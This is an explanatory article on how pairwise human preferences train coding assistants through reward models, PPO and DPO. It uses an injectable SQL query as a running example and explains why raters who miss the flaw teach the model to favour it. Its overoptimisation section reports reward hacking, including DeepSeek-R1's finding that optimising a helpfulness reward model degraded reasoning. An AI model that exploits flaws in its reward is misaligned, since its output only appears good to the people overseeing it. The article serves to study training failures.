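# How pairwise human preferences shape what coding assistants learn

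## What does a rater do when comparing two pieces of code?

A coding assistant is a program that writes, explains and repairs code when a user asks in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece (token) at a time. Developers train many of these models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, a rater, who may be a paid annotator or a user casting a vote, reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that raters picked.

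A rater's choice records the rater's opinion, not whether the code works or is safe to run on a public website, and the rater can be wrong about both. How much this matters depends on how raters compare two pieces of code and how developers use the resulting choices.

### From pretraining to RLHF

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model a very large amount of text, including a lot of code, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model can continue a half-written function quite well. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. A pretrained model given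 a question about a bug might answer it, or might continue with three more questions, because forum pages often look like that.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap by training the model to imitate good responses that people have written to sample prompts. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta told its annotators to write responses that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless.

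RLHF usually follows, in three steps:

1. **Collect choices.** Developers show raters a prompt with two responses and record which response each rater prefers. The prompt, the two responses and the label together form a preference pair.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second neural network, often a copy of the language model with a different last layer, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers adjust it until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
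3. **Train the policy.** The policy is the language model in training. It writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well.

(Ouyang and colleagues also speak of three steps, but they count supervised fine-tuning as one of them and treat collecting choices and fitting the reward model as a single step.)

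Raters have no part in training the policy. In this step for InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model supplied all the scores. Developers can then repeat the cycle with responses from the improved policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds at Meta.

### The comparison task

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that fetches a row from a database by user name. One model writes Response A:

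```python
def get_user(conn, username):
    """Return the row for this user name, or None if there is no match."""
    # Build the query for the requested user
    query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '{username}'"
    # Run the query and return the first matching row
    cursor = conn.cursor()
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

Another model writes Response B:

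```python
def get_user(c, u):
    return c.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ?", (u,)).fetchone()
```

Response A is tidier, but it has a serious security flaw. It pastes the user name directly into the query, which allows SQL injection. In this attack, someone types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a field meant for ordinary data, and the program runs it as part of its own query. If an attacker enters the user name `' OR '1'='1`, the condition is true for every row in the table, and the function returns a row that may belong to someone else.

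Response B passes the name to the database as a parameter, separate from the query, so whatever the user typed counts as a name and nothing more. For an ordinary name like `alice` both functions return the same row. (A name with an apostrophe, say `O'Brien`, makes Response A fail with a syntax error. A rater who ran the code might stumble on that without knowing anything about attacks.)

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a real comparison task at the chip maker NVIDIA and published its guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their dataset has 40,476 comparisons, 8,857 of them about code, and the raters for code needed work experience in software engineering. A rater saw the conversation so far and two responses from different models. The code responses averaged about 2,100 characters, several times the length of either function above.

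The rater first checks whether to skip the task, for instance because it contains personal data. The rater then scores each response from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and justifies each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. After that, the rater chooses the preferred response and explains the choice in a sentence or two. Raters are supposed to base this preference first on overall helpfulness, then on correctness, then on clarity. They may use a search engine but no AI tools.

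For code, Wang and colleagues also asked raters to consider whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles. The guidelines don't include running the code or checking it for security holes.

So a rater who has never heard of SQL injection will find reasons on the form to prefer Response A, and nothing on the form that would lead them to its vulnerability. A rater who knows about injection has good grounds for marking Response B "much better", the label for cases where one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. But the guidelines prescribe the same label for major differences in readability and formatting, so the strongest possible vote for a response can mean either that the other one is broken or that it is hard to read or badly formatted.

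Many raters at least thought about correctness. In the code portion, 55.1% of the short justifications contained a word such as "accurate" or "incorrect". The real share of raters who considered it is probably higher, because the count relied on a short list of common words.

Comparing code carefully is slow. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), 18 software developers compared pairs of programs. They spent an average of 6.8 minutes on each question about correctness and 9 minutes on each question about efficiency or security.

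Projects differ in how they record close comparisons. Wang and colleagues offered three degrees of preference in each direction (slightly better, better, much better) and an option to reject both responses, but no tie. A rater who could not decide between two responses was to mark the shorter one as slightly better. A rater who thought the two database functions were equally good would therefore choose the safe one only because it is shorter.

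*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a six-point scale without a midpoint. In that study, 73 people with computer science degrees compared Python snippets and had to explain their choice when they picked one of the two middle values. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead encouraged ties, but dropped them when it trained the reward model. For Llama 3, Meta added a stage in which raters could edit the response they had just chosen, so some prompts had three ranked responses: edited, chosen, and rejected.

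Several people usually judge each pair, and researchers then combine their answers. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair and kept the three that were closest together. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair. Otherwise, they averaged the three, and if the average rounded to zero, they left the pair out of reward model training.

After this filtering, agreement on code was very high, at 0.897 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The filtering inflated the score by removing outlying answers and the most disputed pairs. High agreement also doesn't mean the raters were right, since three raters who all overlook the injection vulnerability can agree perfectly.

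### Why choices, and where the method comes from

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games, not to write code. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. They could also declare a tie, which the researchers stored as half a vote for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two, and the researchers discarded those pairs. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

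Christiano and colleagues asked raters to choose between clips instead of scoring each one out of ten, because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Two raters can give the same clip a seven and a five, and one rater's scoring may drift over an afternoon.

To test whether comparisons lose information, they also replaced the human with a program so that the true scores were available. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. So the main reason to use comparisons is that people make them more consistently than they assign scores, though comparisons also improve learning on some tasks.

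Developers could instead have people demonstrate the right behaviour, but this is sometimes too difficult. Nobody can easily steer a robot with many joints through a backflip, for example, although most people can recognise one. Comparisons let developers train for behaviour that people "can only *recognize*", as Christiano and colleagues put it, and they let non-experts do the teaching.

The argument that judging is easier than demonstrating applies only partly to code. Reading two functions is often quicker than writing a good one, but the argument assumes that the person can recognise the better behaviour on sight. Flaws are much harder to see in eight lines of database code than in a two-second clip of a falling robot.

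A separate reward model saves human labour. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically watch. Christiano and colleagues used human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, because the reward model provided the feedback for the rest.

Five years later, InstructGPT applied the approach to a broad range of written requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced many more comparisons. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

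Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time, ignoring ties. These rates are respectable for a fuzzy task, but they are weak evidence about how raters judge code. OpenAI chose its contractors for their agreement with researchers and their handling of sensitive material, and the criteria did not include a programming test. Requests about code were also very rare in the training data.

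By 2025, human comparisons had become one of several training signals. Wang and colleagues describe recent work that uses rule-based rewards for mathematics, logic and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer (for code, by running tests). They say human feedback is still important where responses are harder to check. Language models had also taken over some of the comparing. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), several models labeled preference pairs using nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight worked examples. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data.

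### True quality, approval and learned reward

Three different things can rank the two database functions, and they need not agree.

True quality is how well the code meets the standards that matter, such as correctness and security. Response B is much better for a function that handles names typed in by strangers. Its cramped variable names are a nuisance, but anyone can fix them in a minute.

Approval is raters' judgment of how good the code is, given their time, tools and knowledge. It depends on who the raters are and what instructions they follow. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but OpenAI told them to do the reverse for the final evaluation, so the same people could have approved of different responses. If eight in ten raters like the comments in Response A and miss the pasted-in name, A gets higher approval than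 B. Ten database engineers comparing the same pair would probably reverse that ranking.

Learned reward is the reward model's estimate of approval, which has errors of its own. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some groups of raters, the models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by those raters and 69.6% of choices by other raters. Some of the errors are unavoidable, since the raters disagreed with each other about as often as the models were wrong.

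A reward model can go wrong even when the labels are perfect. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues took their labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and collected them all at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the preferences in the labels. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

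The same can happen with the database functions. Suppose database engineers rate the pair and most of them choose Response B, so that approval and true quality agree. The reward model may still score Response A higher if the response with more comments won most of the other pairs and few of those pairs were decided by how a query was built. Because the policy trains on that score, it would become more likely to paste user names into queries, even though most of the raters rejected that approach.

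## How do choices between answers change the model?

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, but raters only label which answer they prefer. To fit a reward model to these labels, developers need a rule that relates a response's score to its probability of winning a comparison.

### From choices to scores

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r, and the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the reward gap:

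P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Equivalently, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A.

To find the scores, developers look for the reward model parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign makes the best fit the lowest number. Each preference pair then contributes

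loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss for a pair is 0.69 if both responses have the same score. It falls to 0.22 if the chosen response scores 1.39 higher and rises to 1.61 if the rejected one does, and it keeps rising as the rejected response's lead grows.

Now suppose many raters compare the two database functions, and a share p of them choose Response A, the commented function that allows SQL injection. Write Δ for the gap r(A) − r(B). Training moves Δ in proportion to the slope of the loss, which means that each choice of A pushes Δ up with strength 1 − σ(Δ) and each choice of B pushes it down with strength σ(Δ). The average upward push is

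p × (1 − σ(Δ)) − (1 − p) × σ(Δ) = p − σ(Δ)

The net push on the gap, Δ, is zero when the predicted share, σ(Δ), equals the observed share, p. If 80% of the choices favour A, the gap settles at ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. At that gap, of every ten choices, eight push it up with strength 0.2 and two push it down with strength 0.8, so the pushes cancel. The two choices against A limit the gap but can't reverse it. If all ten favoured A, no finite gap would balance the pushes, and Δ would rise slowly until training stopped.

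This balance usually comes from many comparable pairs, because developers rarely collect enough labels on any one pair. A single network scores all the pairs, so a change that raises the score of one commented function tends to raise the scores of others like it. The network can instead memorise the training pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt at once.

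### From scores to a new policy

The obvious next step would be to train the policy to get the highest score it can. But the reward model is only reliable for responses that resemble the ones raters compared, so developers also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to some prompt, and π₀(y) for the probability under the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The policy's objective is to maximise

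average learned reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that the policy writes. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would seldom have written. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. It also preserves some variety in the policy's answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

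This objective has an exact solution:

π_best(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z, the sum of these products over all possible responses. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof starts by taking logarithms of the solution, which gives r(y) = β ln(π_best(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β × KL(π, π_best). The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_best, so no other policy can do better.

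Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either database function. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z and leaves odds of exp(1.39/β) to 1 in favour of Response A. With β = 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1. The injectable function then has about 94% of the two functions' combined probability, although only 80% of raters preferred it.

With β = 1, the policy would reproduce the raters' 80%. Any smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, set β to 0.05 in most of its runs. With a gap of 1.39, that value would make the optimal odds about a trillion to one. A run with a limited number of updates will usually stop well short of such odds. Reward models also differ in the range of their scores, so the same β can have different effects in different projects. Still, when β is small, the optimal policy almost always gives the answer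 the majority preferred, whether that majority was 80% or 95%.

The way a project combines its labels can add to the exaggeration. Suppose three independent raters judge each pair, each with an 80% chance of choosing A, and the project records only the majority's choice. A then wins 89.6% of the recorded comparisons, even though each rater's chance of choosing it is still 80%. The gap settles at 2.15 instead of 1.39, and with β = 0.5 the optimal odds rise from 16 to 1 to about 74 to 1.

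The starting probabilities matter as much as the scores. If the starting model wrote the injectable version once for every hundred safe ones, multiplying those odds by 16 would still leave it writing the safe version about six times as often. RLHF in this form reweights what the model could already write, so a model that learned to write mostly safe code in earlier training can keep doing so despite some bad feedback.

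### How PPO approaches the optimum

Computing Z would mean scoring every possible response to a prompt, and there are far too many. So developers approach the optimum by trial and error, most famously with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. It draws each token at random according to its current probabilities, so one prompt can lead to Response A on one occasion and Response B on another.
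2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A token that has become more likely than it was under the starting model costs something, and one that has become less likely earns a small bonus.
4. A fourth network, the value model, predicts the reward that the policy can expect from each point in the response. Developers usually start it as a copy of the reward model. The amount by which the result beats the prediction is the advantage.
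5. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20% is common) within a round, PPO gives no further credit for moving it in that direction.
6. The value model learns from the rewards that actually came in, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

In a toy case, the policy can only write the two database functions and starts out writing each half of the time. The reward model scores them +0.69 and −0.69, and the value model predicts the average, 0. Response A scores above the prediction and Response B below it, so A becomes more likely and its penalty grows. When A has reached 94%, it loses 0.32 to the penalty, while B gains 1.07 because it is now rarer than it was at the start. Both end up at about 0.38, so neither scores above the prediction any longer, and the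 policy stops changing at the same 16 to 1 ratio that the formula gives.

Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also teaches the model which kinds to avoid, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026. This is a drawback for code because the score comes only after the last token, so a good score for Response A tends to make both its helpful comments and its injectable query more probable.

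### DPO: training on the pairs directly

PPO runs several large networks at once and has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

Their method uses the optimum in reverse. The solution above says which policy is best for a given reward, but the same equation also says for which reward a given policy is best:

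r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is as hard to compute as before. But the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same in both, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

To compute this formula, developers run the chosen and rejected responses through the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, and record the probability each model assigns to each response. They then adjust the policy to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Updates are larger for pairs the policy ranks incorrectly than for pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

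For the database functions, the 80% share again requires a gap of ln 4. In DPO, this gap equals β times the logarithm of the change in odds. With β = 0.5 and equal starting odds, the model favours the injectable function 16 to 1, as with PPO. DPO is simpler to run, but it produces the same preference from the same labels.

DPO and PPO differ outside the ideal case. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while PPO uses scores for new responses that the policy writes during training, including responses to prompts that no rater has seen. The DPO loss also depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Rafailov and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. They tested models of up to 6 billion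 parameters on summaries, dialogue and film reviews, but not on code.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between those scores. The predicted choices therefore stay the same and, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, so does the optimal policy. This means preference pairs contain no information about whether a response is good in absolute terms. If both responses to a prompt allow SQL injection, one is still labelled the better response, and the label looks the same as one from a pair of excellent answers. The zero point that scores need is set by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the demonstrations its labellers had written averaged zero.

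The labels also come without reasons, which causes more trouble for code. Response A differs from Response B in its comments, its docstring, its variable names, its length and the way it builds the query. A label in favour of A is compatible with any of these having decided the matter, or with a mixture. (It is equally silent about who the dissenters were: two database engineers who spotted the flaw count the same as two people who clicked the wrong button.)

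Suppose a simple reward model scores code on only two features, whether it has comments and whether it passes the user name safely as a parameter, by adding a weight for each one present. Raters have compared only A with B. The table shows three sets of weights that produce the required gap of 1.39, and the score each set would give a new Response C that has both features.

| Weight for comments | Weight for safe query | A: comments, injectable | B: no comments, safe | C: comments, safe |
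|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 2.39 | 1 | 2.39 | 1 | 3.39 |
| 0 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

All three sets of weights fit the raters' choices equally well. But with β = 0.5 and equal starting odds, the first makes the optimal policy equally likely to produce A and C, the second favors C by about 7 to 1, and the third favors A by 16 to 1. In the third case, the reward model has learned from the raters' choices to score safe queries lower, even though the raters may never have noticed how either query worked.

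Comparisons of A with C, unlike more comparisons of A with B, would show which set of weights is right, because A and C differ in only one of the features. This works only if the raters can see the difference. Real reward models have billions of parameters instead of two weights, and real datasets contain many kinds of pairs, so much of this ambiguity goes away. It remains wherever two features nearly always occur together in the training pairs. Because the policy can write responses that have one feature without the other, its training may reveal that the reward model credits the wrong one.

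### Overoptimisation

Training on the learned reward usually improves the responses at first. But if developers optimise hard enough, the policy starts to produce responses that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. Overoptimisation is the point at which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure levels off or falls.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true human preferences throughout training would have taken an enormous number of labels, so the researchers replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on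 those labels and optimised against them while measuring the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training of the policy: it writes n responses, and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

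best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much each step helps at first, and b measures how quickly the help turns into harm. For reinforcement learning, the formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gold score falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

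Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted reward models of all sizes, while *b* shrank smoothly as they grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance whatever their size. Perhaps surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimise faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

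Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between learned and gold reward. The first is random error in the learned reward. If this error is independent of the gold reward, selecting for high scores partly selects for responses whose scores are too high by chance. When the gold reward and the error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, only half of any improvement in the learned reward is real, on average. The gold score still rises in this case, so noise of this kind can't explain why it eventually falls. The second explanation, which can account for the fall, is that the policy produces responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better among the pairs that the reward model learned from, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, and the policy can write answers far longer than any in those pairs.

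One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among ten responses. Among a hundred, the highest-scoring response was a confused description of a tornado, which got almost four times the sponge's learned reward but a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model also wrongly scored above the sponge. The researchers warn that single questions are noisy, and their curves describe averages. Still, the gold model is itself trained on raters' choices, so its scores stand in for approval rather than true quality.

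In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy stopped moving sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's newest responses and refitting the reward model should help more than the penalty, because it adds the unfamiliar responses to the training data. Their formula predicts that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but they did not test this.

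All of this is 2022 work with GPT-3 models, from before human comparisons became one training signal among several. But Lambert still calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective". The basic finding has held up in newer settings:

- DPO does not escape the problem by doing without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward, and the curve described them well.
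- Larger reward models seem to tolerate harder optimisation in practice. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, runs with reward models of 70 billion parameters benefited from a lower β, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and runs with smaller ones did not.
- *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that optimising against a reward model for helpfulness led to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward, and that performance on complex reasoning tasks suffered.

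The safe amount of optimisation should depend on how many comparisons went into the reward model, but the 2022 study found no clean formula for this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like the square root of ln M or of K, whichever is smaller. More comparisons therefore don't help if the policy can barely move, nor does letting it move further help if the reward model was trained on little data. The sensible limit on K grows very slowly, with the logarithm of M. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by about 40%.

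Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, on prompts that included some code. The predicted curve fitted the results closely, and much better than curves proportional to M or its square root. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted about as well, so the strongly diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. They used no human labels and did not train a policy, but selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written.

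They also repeated the test with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, and found the same pattern. This is encouraging for anyone with careless raters, but the simulated rater was still more likely to pick the response with the higher gold score in every pair that wasn't tied, so its errors could average out over many comparisons. When eight raters in ten prefer the injectable function, the errors all favour that function, and more comparisons only make the estimate of its 1.39 lead more precise.

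## What does the model learn when raters cannot see the difference that matters?

Most people who pick the function that allows SQL injection have probably not weighed the flaw and decided to accept it. They never noticed it. Three premises determine what training makes of their choices:

1. The learned reward fits the raters' choices.
2. The raters' choices depend only on what they perceive in the responses.
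3. The policy follows the learned reward.

If all three premises hold, preference training gives the policy no direct information about a difference that raters can't perceive. Each premise is roughly true but has exceptions.

### Testing the premises

The learned reward fits the raters' choices only if there are enough comparisons and the reward model is flexible enough. Where the fit is poor, the errors might favour safe code by chance, but nobody can count on that. However, a reward model trained on flaws that raters catch might also give lower scores to code with similar flaws that they miss.

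Raters' choices depend only on what they perceive. This is close to a truism if perception includes everything a rater gets from reading the code, running it, looking things up or just finding it suspicious. But it means the outcome depends on working conditions, such as whether raters run the code.

The KL penalty and the starting model limit how far the policy follows the learned reward. If raters can't tell Response A from Response C, the commented function with a safe query, the two get the same score, and training leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the starting model wrote nine functions like C for every one like A, the trained policy will too. A flaw that raters overlook becomes more common only if it comes along with something they like.

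### When tidy code tends to be safer

Raters who see only tidiness can still make a model's code safer if tidy code is safer on average. Suppose the starting model writes tidy and untidy functions equally often, and 70% of the tidy ones and 50% of the untidy ones are safe, so 60% are safe overall. If training raises the share of tidy functions to 94%, the safe share becomes 0.94 × 70% + 0.06 × 50%, or about 69%.

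More training can't raise the safe share above 70%, because a reward that depends only on tidiness doesn't change the mix of safe and unsafe code among the tidy functions. A real reward model might do a little better, since it may also reward safe queries themselves if they appeared mostly in the functions that raters chose. If the two percentages were swapped, so that untidy code was safer, the same training would reduce the safe share from 60% to about 51%.

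There is some evidence that visible quality correlates with security in code that people wrote. *Examining the Relationship of Code and Architectural Smells with Software Vulnerabilities* (Sultana, Codabux and Williams, 2020) compared classes, the units that make up Java programs, in Apache Tomcat, Apache CXF and Android. Classes with reported vulnerabilities were more likely to have certain "code smells", surface signs of poor design such as the God Class, which does most of a system's work itself. But big classes also have more code that could contain flaws, and these smells concern the structure of whole classes, not the comments and variable names that make Response A attractive.

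The evidence on code from language models is thinner. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) examined 65,663 Python programs by 73 models, using tools that inspect code without running it. Passing the tests often came with structural trade-offs rather than simpler code across the board. Security warnings were too rare to show whether tidier programs were safer, as expected for solutions to self-contained programming puzzles. So we can't assume that a preference for tidy code makes an assistant's code more secure.

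### Right lesson, no lesson, wrong lesson

Now take the original pair, the tidy injectable Response A and the cramped but safe Response B. Assume again that the starting model writes both equally often and that β is 0.5. What the policy learns depends on what raters do about the flaw:

- **They see it.** If 95% of them choose the safe function, the reward gap is 2.94 in its favour, and the optimal policy writes it 361 times for every injectable one.
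- **They see no difference and pick at random.** Each function wins half the comparisons, the gap is zero and the policy keeps its starting odds.
- **They miss it and go by the comments and variable names.** If 80% choose the injectable function, the optimal odds are again 16 to 1 for the wrong answer.

Therefore, a careful rater who reads both functions and follows the readability guidelines but misses the injection vulnerability does more damage than one who clicks at random.

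### Does random error matter?

Raters who can tell which response is better also make careless mistakes. Suppose 90% of raters would pick the better response, but one label in five is recorded backwards, regardless of which response the rater preferred. The better response then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but the better response still gets the higher reward.

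In general, if a share p of raters would choose a response and a fraction f of labels flip, the recorded share is

p′ = ½ + (1 − 2f) × (p − ½)

While f is below one half, flipping pulls the share towards 50% but not past it. In the example, the optimal odds in favour of the better response drop from 81 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Developers could restore the original odds by lowering β from 0.5 to about 0.24, but that would also amplify every other gap, including any that favour the worse response. They would also need more labels to distinguish a small gap from no gap.

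This assumes that raters' mistakes don't favour one kind of response. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check that assumption. It analyses two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which some people scored identical or very similar items more than once. One PRISM annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the same person's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases.

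The inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

These data are ratings of harm, not comparisons of code, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering would improve a reward model. Part of the link may also be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, averaging would not remove a bias like this. If hurried raters tend to choose whichever function has more comments, their haste produces systematic error, to which the formula above doesn't apply.

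### How many experts are enough?

Real groups of raters are mixed. Suppose a share e of them are experts who choose the safe function 95% of the time, while the rest choose the tidy one 80% of the time. The tidy function's share of the votes is

0.05 × e + 0.8 × (1 − e) = 0.8 − 0.75e

This is above 50% whenever e is below 40%, so a group in which one rater in three is an expert still teaches the model the wrong lesson, even though its experts are almost always right.

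| Share of experts | Tidy function wins a single vote | Tidy function wins a majority of three | Optimal odds from single votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 16 to 1 for tidy |
| 20% | 65% | 72% | 3.4 to 1 for tidy |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | even |
| 60% | 35% | 28% | 3.4 to 1 for safe |
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 361 to 1 for safe |

Majority voting protects against careless labels, but it makes the labels worse when fewer than 40% of raters are experts. At 20%, a random panel of three has an expert majority only about one time in ten, so the experts are usually outvoted. A single rater picks the tidy function 65% of the time, but a majority of three picks it 3 × 0.65² − 2 × 0.65³, or about 72%, of the time, and a majority of nine about 83%.

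Collecting more labels doesn't help either, because the tidy function's share of the votes just settles closer to 65%. The safe function would come out ahead by luck about 17% of the time with nine votes, but only about one time in a thousand with 101.

How large e is in practice depends on the flaw. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java code change. Participants were not told beforehand that the study was about security. For 80 of them, the change pasted an employee ID into an SQL query, much as Response A does with a user name, and 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so that a user could gain by entering a negative one. Only 14 (21%) found that flaw.

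If everyone who finds the flaw counts as an expert, the tidy response gets 31% of the votes under the formula when the flaw is SQL injection, and 64% when it is the missing range check. Braz and colleagues then warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. This raised the share who found the missing range check to 32%, but the tidy response would still get 56% of the votes. These figures are rough because the participants reviewed one piece of code instead of comparing two, and because the 95% and 80% are illustrative.

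### Pooling raters who know different things

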